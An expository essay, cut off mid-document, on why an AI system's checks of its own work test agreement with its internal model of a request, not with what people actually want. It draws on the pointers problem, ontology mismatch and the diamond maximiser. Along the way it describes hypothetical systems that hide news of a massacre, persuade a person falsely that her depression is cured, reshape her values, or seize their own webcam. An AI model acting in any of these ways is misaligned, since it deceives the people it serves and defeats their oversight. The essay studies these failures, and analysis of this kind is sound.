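# Why a system's checks on its own work cannot confirm that it has understood what people want

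## What a self-check compares, and which errors it cannot see

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on a request works from an internal stand-in for what the person wants. In a system trained by reward, the stand-in may be a learned function that scores outcomes. In a chatbot or a software agent, it is more often an interpretation of a few sentences of instruction. Many systems also review their work before they hand it over. For example, a language model may reread its answer, a coding agent may run tests, and a planner may score its plan a second time. These reviews catch many mistakes, but they measure the output against the stand-in. If the stand-in is wrong, an output can match it perfectly and still not be what the person wants.

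*Intent* is what the person wants done, whether or not they said it fully. The *representation of intent* is whatever stands for that intent inside the system. A *self-check* is any test of a system's output against a standard that comes from the same system. *Coherence* is agreement between the output and the system's representation, or among the system's outputs. *Correspondence* is agreement between the representation, or the output, and the person's intent. A self-check tests coherence, but people usually want to know about correspondence.

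Whether a check is a self-check depends on where its standard comes from, so a check by a human reviewer can still be one. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 people with no training in data visualisation as they used ChatGPT to make and read charts over 60 sessions. It points out that users need to judge the chart itself, but also use it as evidence to judge ChatGPT's claims about the data. They therefore check ChatGPT's claims against a chart that ChatGPT drew.

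### Deleting old backups

An office administrator asks an AI agent to delete backup files older than 90 days. She wants to keep files under legal hold, which the company must preserve because of a lawsuit, but she doesn't mention this because everyone she works with takes it for granted. The agent's understanding of the task includes only the age rule. The disk holds 300 backups older than 90 days, 20 of them on hold. A bug in the agent's script, perhaps a mix-up of date formats, also selects 5 newer files. The deletion list therefore has 305 files, of which the administrator would want 280 deleted.

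Before deleting anything, the agent compares the list with its rule.

| Files on the list | Number | Agent's rule | Administrator's intent | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 90 days, no hold | 280 | delete | delete | pass |
| Older than 90 days, on hold | 20 | delete | keep | pass |
| Newer than 90 days | 5 | keep | keep | fail |

The check flags the 5 newer files, and the agent takes them off the list. Those were *execution slips*, outputs that depart from the system's own representation of intent. The 20 held files, which a court might ask for, are on the list because of a *representation error*, a difference between the representation and the intent. The check passes all 20 because each is older than 90 days. This is a *false pass*, in which a check passes an output that fails the outside standard. The agent can now report truthfully that it has examined all 300 files and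 that every one satisfies the rule, but 20 of the original 25 wrong entries remain.

Running the same check again would give the same result. The agent would reach a different verdict if it checked the company's register of legal holds or asked the administrator whether any old backups must stay. The register and her answer are *outside signals*, information about the intent that does not pass through the system's own representation.

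A self-check can also do damage, because it moves the output towards the agent's representation of the task, which is an improvement only where that representation is right. Suppose the bug had instead dropped 3 of the held files from the list, so that they would have escaped deletion by accident. A diligent agent checking the list against the age rule would find 3 old files missing and put them back.

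An unspoken exception is probably the most obvious source of representation error. Such errors can also arise when a person cares about things that nobody observes directly (the pointers problem), or uses a concept that doesn't exactly match any of the objects and properties the system uses to describe the world (an ontology mismatch).

### Where the words come from

Correspondence and coherence are rival theories of truth in philosophy. Under the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it agrees with the facts. Under the coherence theory, it is true if it fits with the rest of a body of beliefs. A familiar objection to the coherence theory is that the parts of a sufficiently detailed fantasy also fit together.

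The psychologist Kenneth Hammond brought coherence and correspondence into the study of human judgment as two kinds of criteria for rationality, as Polonioli (2015) recounts in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*. A person can meet one and fail the other. Someone who gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails has probabilities that add up to 100% but don't match the coin. Hammond advised using both criteria, particularly in public policy, according to *Kenneth Hammond, PhD*, a profile from FABBS, a federation of behavioural-science societies. His notion of coherence was wider than the one a self-check involves, because it included agreement with norms such as Bayes's theorem, which the person making the judgment might never have heard of.

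Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar difficulty in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), as part of an argument about whether a language could be private to one person. A man is unsure whether he remembers a train's departure time correctly, so he calls to mind how the page of the timetable looked. Wittgenstein denies that this confirms anything if the remembered page cannot itself be tested. He compares it to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it printed was true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent". His newspaper example can also be used to show which errors such a check catches. A second copy can reveal that a smudged figure in the first was a printing fault, which is a slip, but it will repeat any figure the reporter got wrong.

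Software engineers make a similar distinction between *verification* ("Am I building the product right?") and *validation* ("Am I building the right product?"). This wording comes from UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides that takes its definitions from a 1984 article by Barry Boehm, then an engineer at the defence contractor TRW. The slides' formal definition of validation is weaker than the slogan, because it has engineers check the finished software against a requirements document, which is itself somebody's representation of what the customer wants. NASA's software handbook starts earlier and treats validation as making sure that such documents define the right behaviours.

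Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, describes both kinds of trouble from experience at TRW. An automated consistency checker found more than 50 significant mismatches between interfaces in the design of a project with 186 modules and 967 inputs and outputs, for less than $30 of computer time. It tested only the design's coherence. The worst defects in requirements were ambiguities that looked definitive, left wide room for conflicting interpretations and came to light much later. Some of the remedy is still done on paper, since rewriting a vague requirement so that an engineer could test it tends to expose the ambiguity. But Boehm also recommends prototypes and early drafts of the user manual, because these let users see, in their own terms, what the system will do.

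### The argument

Write *I* for the intent, *M* for the representation of it, *y* for the output and *V* for the verdict. A self-check is a procedure that takes the output and the representation and returns a verdict:

V = v(y, M)

Many checks also involve chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Let *r* stand for that randomness, which has no connection with the user, so that V = v(y, M, r). Now hold *y* and *M* fixed. Only *r* can still move the verdict, and *r* has nothing to do with *I*. It follows that

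P(I | y, M, V) = P(I | y, M)

The left side is the probability of a given intent for someone who has the output, the representation and the verdict, and the right side is the same probability without the verdict. They are equal, so the verdict adds no information about the intent beyond what the output and the representation already provide.

Suppose a second administrator works at a company with no lawsuits and really does want every backup older than 90 days gone. She types the same request as the first administrator, and the agent forms the same *M*, draws up the same list and reaches the same verdict. The pass is correct for her and wrong for the first administrator, even though the check had the same inputs in both cases. Ten more rounds of review would not separate the two cases, because each new verdict depends only on the output, the representation and the earlier verdicts, and so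 in the end on *y*, *M* and chance.

Even under the equation, the verdict still has value to an administrator who has not opened the list. If the check fails, she learns that something on the list breaks the agent's own rule. If it passes, she can be more confident than before, because the slips are mostly gone. The check can also collect facts about the world. An agent that looks at the disk to see which files its script picked out learns something new about *y*, but it still holds the files to the standard *M*. Similarly, when a coding agent runs tests it wrote itself, the program really runs, but the expected results come from the agent's reading of the task.

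The closest published theorem is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint, Wang (2026) constructs two worlds in which the questions, the stated confidences and every other signal derived from the model are identical. Only the true answers differ, so the model is well calibrated in one world and badly calibrated in the other. A procedure without access to the true answers must give the same estimate of calibration error in both worlds. In at least one world, that estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two true calibration errors.

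Wang's proof seems to overstate the possible gap between confidence and accuracy. It allows a gap as high as 1 at every level of confidence, but accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The argument still holds with a smaller gap. For example, a model might claim 90% confidence in every answer and be right 90% of the time in one world and 50% in another. Its true calibration error is 0 percentage points in the first world and 40 in the second, so any estimate made without the answers is off by at least 20 points in at least one of them. The case of the two administrators has the same structure, with the user's intent in place of the answer key.

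Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge*, make the same point about language models without the mathematics. They discuss two common checks: self-consistency, which samples several answers from a model and keeps the most frequent, and using a language model as a judge. They argue that both measure states inside the model rather than whether the answer is true. An error that the model absorbed consistently in training will appear in every sample, so comparing samples is like Wittgenstein's example of checking a newspaper against another copy of the same paper. Their main concern is implicit knowledge, the unwritten habits of reasoning and judgment that a model picks up from its training data. Readers have no source to check this knowledge against, so they propose writing it down in a form that people can inspect and endorse. An unstated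 intent also leaves readers with no source to check against, but in that case the user may be the only person who can supply the standard.

### Error rates after a self-check

How much a self-check helps depends on the mix of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets 20% of its tasks wrong, 15% through slips and 5% through representation errors, with no task in both groups. The self-check catches 90% of the slips, and the agent repairs those correctly without spoiling any good work. Slips fall to 1.5% of tasks, while representation errors stay at 5%. The total error rate drops from 20% to 6.5%, but the share of errors that come from a wrong representation rises from 25% to about 77%.

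In general, with slip rate *s*, representation-error rate *m* and catch rate *c*:

remaining errors = s(1 − c) + m

share due to representation = m / (s(1 − c) + m)

As the catch rate approaches 100%, the total error rate approaches *m*, and representation error's share of it approaches 100%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% in the example lowers the total to 5.15%, of which 97% is representation error. A better self-check could then lower the total by at most another 0.15 percentage points. If some tasks had both faults, the total still could not fall below *m*, because repairing the slip would leave the representation error. If the agent discarded flagged outputs instead of repairing them, then at the 90% catch rate it would deliver 86.5% of its tasks, and about 7.5% of the delivered work would be wrong.

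A user may correctly notice that the agent has become much more reliable since it began checking its own work. But most of the errors that still reach her are now ones the check cannot detect, and the agent marks the work containing them as passed.

The catch rate will probably fall below 90% as models improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as judges of answers from 15 generators of differing ability. Weak generators' wrong answers were easier to reject because they often contained surface-level errors, such as self-contradictions. Stronger generators made fewer errors of that kind. Suppose a better agent slips on 3% of tasks, its self-check catches only 60% of those slips, and representation errors remain at 5%. Checking now reduces the total error rate from 8% to 6.2%, a drop of 1.8 points compared with 13.5 for the weaker agent, and representation errors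 make up about 81% of the remaining errors. The experiment is evidence only about the catch rate. It does not estimate how often models misread what people want, because a subtle mistake in reasoning is still a slip if the model understood the task.

Slips also may not be the larger group at the start. Boehm found that errors in requirements and design outnumbered errors in coding on large software projects at TRW and IBM. Some of the requirements and design errors were incomplete statements of the problem, which checking against the statement would not expose. Others were inconsistencies between parts of a design, which the $30 checker was good at finding, so not all of the early errors were errors of representation.

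### What the argument leaves open

When the representation *M* is accurate, an output that coheres with it also corresponds to the intent. In the arithmetic above, this happens in 95 tasks out of 100. The self-check did not establish that *M* is accurate and cannot identify the other 5 tasks, but a person who has separate grounds for trusting *M*, such as a long record of similar jobs for the same user, can reasonably rely on a pass.

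A system may also have better information than it used when it acted. The agent that drew up the list from the age rule alone might immediately answer no if someone asked whether to delete files under legal hold. If *M* is only the rule that the script followed, the 20 files are a representation error. If *M* is everything the model could bring to bear on the question, they are a slip, and a better-aimed self-check could find them. The equation holds on either reading, but it does not account for the effort of extracting information. Mathematicians, for example, learn something from checking a written proof even though it already contains everything that decides whether it is valid.

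Some evidence suggests that language models contain useful signals of this sort. In Wang's data, the confidence of three models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, tracked how often they were right, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Finding this out required an answer key. For two of the three models, confidence did not significantly track the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Wang's phrase for self-evaluation without answers, "zero information", is therefore fair as a worst-case claim about calibration but would be misleading as a general description of how informative a model's confidence is.

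Finally, *M* may hold several representations that are partly independent of one another. Suppose the agent had already read the company's retention policy, which mentions legal holds. The age rule and the policy disagree about 20 files. A check that compares the two will find the disagreement and show that at least one of them is wrong for this task, but not which one.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary experiments suggesting that such comparisons can be surprisingly effective. The researchers used a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to check the output of GPT-5. When the small model judged each solution in the ordinary way, it accepted deceptive ones. The researchers then used the same model to measure how much more probable a set of solutions to different questions was when taken together than when taken one at a time. Deceptive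 solutions scored lower on this measure, even when the small model could not understand their content. Deception may be a favourable case, because a false answer does not fit with the honest ones in the set. If the same misunderstanding shaped all the answers, they would presumably still fit together quite well.

Running the same model again in a fresh conversation seems to provide a less independent check than one might hope. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, collected wrong answers from six models across five datasets and had the models judge them, each time in a fresh context and with the source of the answer hidden. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were consistently higher when the answer was its own, even after adjusting for how lenient each model was as a judge and how easy each model's errors were to accept. The study covers errors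 of fact, and higher odds do not mean that a model can never catch its own errors. The result fits the idea that whatever misled the model the first time still affects it when it checks.

*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a corresponding limit for groups of reviewers. A blind spot that the critics share sets a floor on the error rate, and adding more critics of the same family cannot bring the rate down to that floor or below it. According to the paper, new sources of evidence, tools, human expertise, independent training data or formal checks can lower the floor if they supply something the existing critics lack. However, a formal check tests a program against a specification, so someone still has to write the legal hold into that specification.

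## Values that depend on things nobody observes: the pointers problem

The administrator with the old backups could settle any doubt about her request by answering one question. Doubt is harder to settle when a wish concerns something the person will never observe. Suppose a woman pays a company to etch her name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque at the last minute, she doesn't get what she wanted, but everything she ever sees will probably be the same as if she had.

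John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gives this example when explaining how he came to write *The Pointers Problem* (2020). The post uses a simple model of a person to show why such wishes are hard to pass on to a machine. One reader doubted that people care about hidden facts for their own sake, and suggested that we want a friend to be happy, rather than pretend to be, because the truth would probably come out and upset us later. That may explain some cases, but it doesn't explain the plaque.

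### A person with a model of the world

Wentworth represents the person as an ideal decision-maker with a causal model of the world. The model is a set of variables, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ), with arrows from causes to effects. A few of the variables are actions she can take, and a few are observations, such as the light that reaches her eyes. Most are *latent variables*, which she infers but never observes directly. Trees, cars and other people's moods are latent. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

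A utility function, u(X), gives a number for how good each state of the world is. The person doesn't know the full state, so she picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

The *do* operator distinguishes making something happen from seeing it happen. If the newspapers report no massacres, she has some evidence that there are none, unless she has closed the newspapers herself.

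A person's utility function u depends on the actual values of its variables, not her beliefs about them. She wants her brother to be happy, not just to look happy to her. Her expected utility is only an estimate of the actual utility, which she may never learn. She can hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, even if she never finds out whether they have.

Nobody can hold a model of the whole world in their head, so Wentworth borrows an idea from programming called *lazy evaluation*. A program can store a rule for producing an endless list and compute only the entries it needs. Similarly, a person's values can cover everyone alive even if she thinks only about the people her decision affects. Suppose her utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), with one term for each person's happiness, and her decision affects only the third person. She needs to compare only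 f(X₃) under each option, because the other terms stay the same whatever she does. One of those other terms is for a stranger in Mumbai, and since she never computes it, a system that could read every calculation in her head would find none about him.

Her choices would not help much either. In a reply to a comment, Wentworth showed that a person who cares about latent variables behaves exactly like one who cares only about what she sees and does. Write O for her observations and average over everything hidden:

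u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)]

The average of u′ over the observations an action might produce, weighted by their probabilities, equals the action's expected utility under u. A person who maximises u′ therefore makes the same choices as one who maximises u, and nobody can tell from any record of a person's behaviour which of the two they maximise.

The action *a* is still an input to u′. Suppose a massacre has a utility of −100 and a 10% chance of happening, and a free press would always report it. If she leaves the press alone and sees no report, u′ is 0. If she silences the press and sees no report, u′ is −10. A system that learned her values only from what she sees, and ignored her action, would score both cases at 0.

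### A killing that stays out of the news

Wentworth's main example is a system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She can inspect only the pictures, not the whole world. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is under way in a country she rarely hears about. Unless the system already gives the killing enough weight to show it to her, she will rank those worlds equal to the peaceful ones. When she does see mass graves, it will probably be in press photographs.

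Suppose the system shows her 100 worlds, of which 30 contain a mass killing, and the press has covered 12 of the killings. She ranks those 12 worlds low and the other 88 high. If the system treats her rankings as direct readings of her values, "she dislikes mass killings" predicts 82 of the 100 correctly and fails on the 18 unreported ones, while the wrong hypothesis, "she dislikes news of mass killings," predicts all 100. A more careful system would treat the rankings as estimates by someone who had seen only the pictures. Both hypotheses would then predict all 100, and the rankings would give no reason to choose between them.

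Suppose the system has learned the wrong hypothesis and a killing is about to begin. If the system does nothing, the killing will happen and the press will report it. Preventing the killing subtracts 10 units of value and suppressing the report subtracts 1. The learned standard subtracts 100 for a report, while the person's own values subtract 100 for a killing.

| Action | Killing happens | Report appears | Score under learned standard | Score under the person's values |
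|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | yes | yes | −100 | −100 |
| Prevent the killing | no | no | −10 | −10 |
| Suppress the report | yes | no | −1 | −101 |

Suppression is the best action under the learned standard and the worst under hers. A self-check recomputes the scores in the fourth column, finds that −1 is the highest and passes the plan. As with the held backup files, a check could also undo a lucky mistake. If a bug had made the system choose prevention, a review would find that suppression scores 9 units higher.

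More rankings of the same kind would not change the verdict, but it might change if the system described the actions it is considering and asked her to rank those. She would presumably reject suppression at once. Wentworth finds that this approach works only under strong conditions. The person has to be able to predict what each action would lead to, and her model of the world has to be accurate enough for those predictions to be right. The actions also have to make sense within her model, and a premodern thinker asked to judge a plan for genetic engineering might lack the concepts to understand it. Apart from these conditions, the system writes the descriptions, so she could approve "reduce coverage of regional unrest" when she would have rejected "hide a massacre".

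### When there is nothing to point to

In the killing example, the person's values concern something that either happens or doesn't, though the system's standard misses it. But someone might also want the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, and not merely want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving her what she wants.

Wentworth sees a conflict between two claims. People value the actual state of the world, not their estimate of it, but the things they value are variables in their own models, and those variables may have no meaning outside the models. He even calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing.

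The *pointers problem* is to say which features of the world, or of another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for an AI system to use the answer as an objective. The name comes from the fact that these variables feel like pointers to real things, rather than parts of a model, to the person who has them. The thing a concept is about is its *referent*.

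Some concepts clearly have a referent in the world. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree tells you something about others. Wentworth argues that even an alien with a very different model of the world could find that pattern, and in his later work on natural latents he tries to make this hope precise. Other concepts, like the perpetual motion machine, probably have no referent.

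In the basic argument about self-checks, the intent was fixed, and the system's representation either matched it or didn't. The two administrators wanted different things, but each wanted something definite. With ghosts, a system might represent the person's wish perfectly, including everything she believes about her ancestors, and there would still be no fact about whether an action had satisfied it, so a pass would be neither correct nor incorrect. No register could supply the missing standard, and her own report that the ghosts seem content would only be her estimate.

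A system could still discover that something was wrong by comparing its model of her beliefs with its own model of the world and finding nothing in its own that corresponded to ghosts. As with the mismatch between the age rule and the retention policy, the system would then know what to ask her, but the comparison would not tell it the answer.

### Her model or a better one

An AI system meant to help a person has to predict what its actions will do, using either the person's model of the world or a better one. Wentworth argues that each choice fails. The person's model may predict badly, and then plans based on it won't work. A better model may not contain the variables that the person's values are about, and then the system can't determine which plans the person would want.

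Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers", uses a less exotic example than ghosts in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). He asks what it would take to help people get rid of depression. People usually talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. For example, poor sleep might cause fatigue, which lowers mood, which makes sleep worse.

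Suppose there are five such problems. A model that links each one directly to every other needs ten links, while a model that links all five to a sixth, hidden variable needs only five. If the simpler model fits about as well, a mind with limited capacity has good reason to use it. But someone who uses it also comes to believe that whether a patient is depressed is a further fact, beyond the five problems. She can then ask whether a patient whose five problems have all cleared up is still depressed, a question that has no meaning in the model with only direct links. She may care about the answer anyway, because she values a variable that her mind introduced for convenience.

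A helper that adopted her model would look for a single underlying cause and might treat her depression badly. A helper that kept the network model would have no variable for depression, and could instead target the nearest thing it could measure, such as whether she believes she has recovered. Demski explicitly describes this failure, in which the system would aim to convince people that depression had been cured. If the system falsely persuaded her that she had recovered, a self-check against that standard would still pass.

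Wentworth suggested treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. Demski thinks this is close but has two reservations. There may be no good translation, in which case the system should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He also sees no strong reason, from the person's point of view, to want a translation at all.

Demski starts instead from what she could reasonably trust. She needs to believe that the system's estimates track the truth about the things she cares about, even if it doesn't share her model. He says the estimates should agree with the truth rather than with her own estimates, since a system could make her agree with it by fooling her. She may even believe that the system tracks the truth better than she does. Demski compares this to meeting a psychiatrist with a doctorate in psychology, a sound grasp of philosophy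 and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed someone is over their own, even without understanding the theory.

This gives the system a standard it can fail to meet, but the person's beliefs about what good tracking looks like set that standard. Unless the system asks her, it can consult only its own representation of those beliefs. She can also be wrong to trust it. Demski accepts that the standard is subjective, because if a hidden variable doesn't objectively exist, nobody else can say what a more accurate model of it would be.

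### Other ways to miss what a person values

Demski separates the ontology mismatch from several other problems that readers of Wentworth's post tended to conflate with it. One is that people don't evaluate options well enough for a system to safely optimize for their approval. A system with a perfect model of a person's judgement would search for options she would approve of, and among a very large number of options, some would look wonderful to her but be terrible. So even a perfect model of her verdicts could misrepresent what she wants.

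Several proposals try to define what she would say if she could think better. In one, called debate, AI systems argue for and against an option and a human judges. Debate would catch bad options if each had a flaw that a person could understand once someone pointed it out. Demski attributes this hypothesis to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, but was pessimistic in the comments that it is true.

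The same behaviour can be explained by different combinations of what a person wants and how irrational she is. A man who keeps losing at chess might want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Armstrong showed that preferring simpler explanations does not remove this ambiguity, and that a system learning values from behaviour can easily end up with the person's values reversed. He concludes that people have to supply further assumptions. A system with the values reversed could check its representation against everything the person had ever done and find no conflict.

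Nobody can write down all of a person's values, so designers would need to give the system a short description of where to find them, such as "do whatever she values". If the system can influence her, it could satisfy this instruction by changing her values into ones that are easier to meet. Her answers are normally an outside source of information, but answers the system has shaped in this way are no longer independent evidence of what she wanted before.

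Demski discusses two ways to limit this. The system could serve the person as she is at each moment. This removes the reason to change her later, but the system's aims will shift whenever hers do. Or it could serve her as she was when she switched it on. Its aims would be more stable, but it might resist her if she changed her mind. He doesn't think either fully solves the problem.

In reply to another comment, Demski points out that if trainers score a system only on its outputs, they can't distinguish a system that has acquired the intended concept from one that has learned to predict the scoring process. In the invented example above, "she dislikes news of mass killings" matched all 100 rankings, so holding back 20 of them for a final test would not have exposed the mistake, even though those rankings came from the person. Demski tentatively suggests treating every kind of feedback as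 a proxy, with none as the final standard, and giving systems feedback on how they reason as well as on what they produce.

### After learning that there are no ghosts

The ghost example seems easy to dismiss, because if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to worry about whether they are happy. One commenter argued that an AI system that shared our mistaken beliefs would waste some effort on things that don't exist, as people already do, but that this wouldn't make it any less aligned.

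Demski makes the example harder by supposing that almost everyone you know tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and that you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives as ways of pleasing them. Losing your belief in ghosts would then disturb much more than a few rituals. But a system that knew how your values would change when you learned the truth could still act on the changed values. So Demski adds that you wouldn't trust the change. You would end up believing something, but you have no confidence now that it would be good.

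He describes three ways you might react:

- You drop the explanations that mention ghosts but otherwise keep your values as they were. Lying is still wrong.
- You drop every value that you had explained through ghosts. You still enjoy beauty and physical pleasure, but you no longer attach much weight to truth, family or diligence.
- You try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted, and you keep only the first group.

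Each reaction gives a system a clear standard to check its work against. A plan that involves lying to a relative would fail after the first reaction and might pass after the second. After the third, the result would depend on where you thought honesty came from. None of the three checks could show that the system was using the right standard. Asking you would not immediately settle which standard is right, because you don't know yet and, in Demski's words, "you need philosophical help to figure out how to update."

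A reader of Demski's post found this contrived, arguing that most of a person's motives, such as the wish to protect her family, don't depend on a ghost variable even if she would mention ghosts when explaining them. This is probably right about ghosts, at least for most people, but it is less reassuring about concepts such as happiness or personhood, which many values do depend on. If one of those concepts turned out to be more like depression than like trees, people could not give it up as easily as they could give up ghosts.

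Another reader thought the problem arises even in a trivial case, such as a woman lighting incense for ghosts. Since there are no ghosts, a full explanation of her behaviour has to mention something else, perhaps conformity or a liking for incense, and some of those motives may be worth serving. Whether a helper should keep lighting the incense depends on which explanation it uses.

### Who decides how a concept carries over

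In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski wrote that designers shouldn't impose a general method for matching one model's concepts to another's, because how to handle a mismatch depends on the person's own preferences. People have found out before that something they valued wasn't real. In Demski's view, an AI system should learn how they think such discoveries ought to be handled, which may differ from how they react in practice.

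Demski also argued that a system should start from the person's beliefs as well as her values. An AI system that believes the moon is made of blue cheese could understand her values perfectly and still make plans that she has good reason not to trust. If she does trust the system's methods of learning, then reasoning from her beliefs will lead to the same conclusions as the system's own reasoning. He knew that starting from people's beliefs sounds like a bad idea given how they actually think, so he meant the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

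Wentworth agreed that the best solution would need this kind of philosophical work, but he was more hopeful about a general method. He thought one could probably exist if it were allowed to report an error in cases like ghosts, as long as it didn't return a wrong match. Demski similarly wanted a system that fails gracefully. Both would have the system stop and report that it had found no counterpart for a concept, which a self-check that only scores plans cannot do.

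In January 2025, Wentworth described what someone can do when a goal relies on a pattern that turns out not to exist. Suppose a farmer wants his new hen to be third in the pecking order, but his hens have no pecking order. He can try to create one, or he can go back to whatever made him want this. Going back works well if the goal was a means to something else. It may not work for Demski's believer, because pleasing the ghosts was the reason she gave for her other values. In the same piece, Wentworth still counted the question of what kind of thing a goal is among the central open problems.

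A review published beneath *The Pointers Problem* offers a formal way for someone to keep her values while she learns. It begins with a coarse description of the world in the terms she cares about, and a reward *r* for each coarse state. Every detailed hypothesis about how the world works then comes with an interpretation map, ι, which assigns each of its detailed states *s* to a coarse one. The value of a detailed state is

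r(ι(s))

For depression, the coarse states could be "depressed" and "not depressed". One hypothesis has a single hidden cause, and its map uses that cause to assign the state. Another has only the network of five problems, and its map might classify someone as depressed if at least three of them persist. The person can discover that the network hypothesis is correct and still want people not to be depressed.

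This shows that values can survive a change of model, but somebody still has to supply the map. Setting the threshold at four problems instead of three would change who counts as depressed without changing any predictions, so no amount of data about patients could show which threshold she meant. The reviewer leaves open how a learner should deal with hypotheses that observations can't separate. The coarse description also never changes, so someone who believes in ghosts would seemingly have to keep sorting every state of the world by how the ghosts were doing.

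Another commenter questioned whether there is one correct description of a person's values. Fractions that approximate π, such as 3, 22/7 and 355/113, trade simplicity against precision, and none is the single true one. Similarly, there may be many reasonable ways to model a person, each attributing somewhat different values to her. Wentworth replied with the example of a robot he had programmed with a utility function. An observer could describe the robot's circuits in ways that suggested other goals, but "the utility function I programmed" would still refer to one thing. Nobody has written down a person's utility function in this way, so the commenter's worry seems to stand, at least for finer distinctions. If two equally good models of her values disagree about a plan, the plan can pass a check against one and fail a check against the other.

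### Understanding a concept and acting on it

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in the comments. He argued that a very capable AI system will understand English and so will know what people mean by their words. You could then find the variable in its model that matches one in yours by describing the concept, which would seem to solve the pointers problem.

Wentworth replied that the system has to do what the person means, not just understand it. He imagined an AI system trained to maximise how often he presses a button, which he promises to press in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may understand exactly what he means and still give him a design with harmful side effects that he is unlikely to notice until after pressing the button.

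Ngo accepted this but called it a separate problem. He distinguished working out what a concept refers to from getting a system to care about it, which he called the motivation problem. You and an alien might fully agree on what human happiness is, and the alien might still be indifferent to it. That is very different from the trouble with a child who believes in ghosts. He also worried that Wentworth's notion of a pointer would vary with the listener. An obedient alien would need only a precise sentence, while another might need labelled examples, surgery on a particular cluster of neurons, or thousands of years of selective breeding. "Pointer" would then seem to mean a whole plan for alignment.

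According to Wentworth, all of these methods face the pointers problem. Whether you use a sentence, a set of examples or direct edits to the system's internals, you have to make sure that your method picks out the thing you want and nothing else. He sets aside the question of whether the system then follows the specification. Even if the system contains a matching variable, people have to know which variable it is before they can build a training signal around it.

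Ngo's distinction seems useful. The backup agent may have understood legal holds and failed to apply what it knew, but in the case of a believer in ghosts, there is no neglected concept to apply. Wentworth's reply explains why a failure like the agent's is hard to rule out from outside. A check based on the system's idea of what a person wants can agree for a long time with one based on its idea of what she will approve. The later thought experiment of the guarded vault is an extreme case of this difficulty.

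A third commenter distinguished two senses of "understanding what I mean." The system's concepts might refer to the same things in the world as the person's, or the system might be very good at predicting how she will react to words and at choosing words that produce a given reaction. The commenter thought Ngo had shown the second but still needed to argue that it leads to the first. The two probably occur together for everyday objects. They are least likely to do so where her reactions are a poor guide to the facts, as they were when she ranked the worlds with unreported killings.

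## A goal defined in concepts the system does not share: the diamond maximiser

Happiness and depression are vague concepts, so a system could easily mistake what a person means by them. Diamond seems much harder to misunderstand. It is carbon in which each atom shares electrons with four other carbon atoms, and anyone who can find the atoms and bonds can measure how much of it there is. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, uses diamond as its example for this reason. It describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

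Even this goal can go wrong if the agent changes its *ontology*, the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. The new ontology may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to the programmers' concept of diamond, a problem called ontology mismatch.

### From atoms to nuclei

The programmers in the thought experiment know about atoms but not what is inside them. Their agent represents the world as a collection of atoms, each with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is a short program that counts type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours. The agent considers only hypotheses in this format, so the program can measure the amount of diamond in any future the agent models.

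AIXI, the standard theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that might predict its inputs. One of these programs might predict the agent's webcam images perfectly and contain a detailed model of the world, but nobody would know where in that model to look for carbon. AIXI can therefore pursue only goals about its own inputs. If the programmers asked it for pictures of diamonds, it could take over the webcam and show itself those pictures.

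Now suppose the agent runs experiments that only nuclear physics explains. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers an agent that adopts a nuclear model, which contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of type 6. The counting program finds no carbon and returns 0 for every outcome. If the agent gives the nuclear model a probability *p* of 99.9999%, the expected amount of diamond from an action *a* is

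p × 0 + (1 − p) × E[diamond | atomic model, a]

Because the first term is the same for every action, the agent ranks its actions only by what they would achieve in the one-in-a-million case that carbon atoms are fundamental.

Arbital's agent can only model the world as made of atoms. It would probably conclude that it is connected to a giant computer, made of atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamond in the universe outside that simulation. It is unclear how such an agent would behave, but it would have no particular reason to make diamond in our universe. Its choice would still pass a self-check, because that choice does score highest under the agent's goal.

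An agent may also change its ontology without discovering any new physics. LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, describes programmers who show an agent graphite and diamond on its webcam and note which parts of its model respond. They may find the carbon concept, then lose it when the agent reorganises its model to save computing time. According to the tutorial, this kind of change is likely to come long before an agent revises its model of physics.

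### Three translations of carbon

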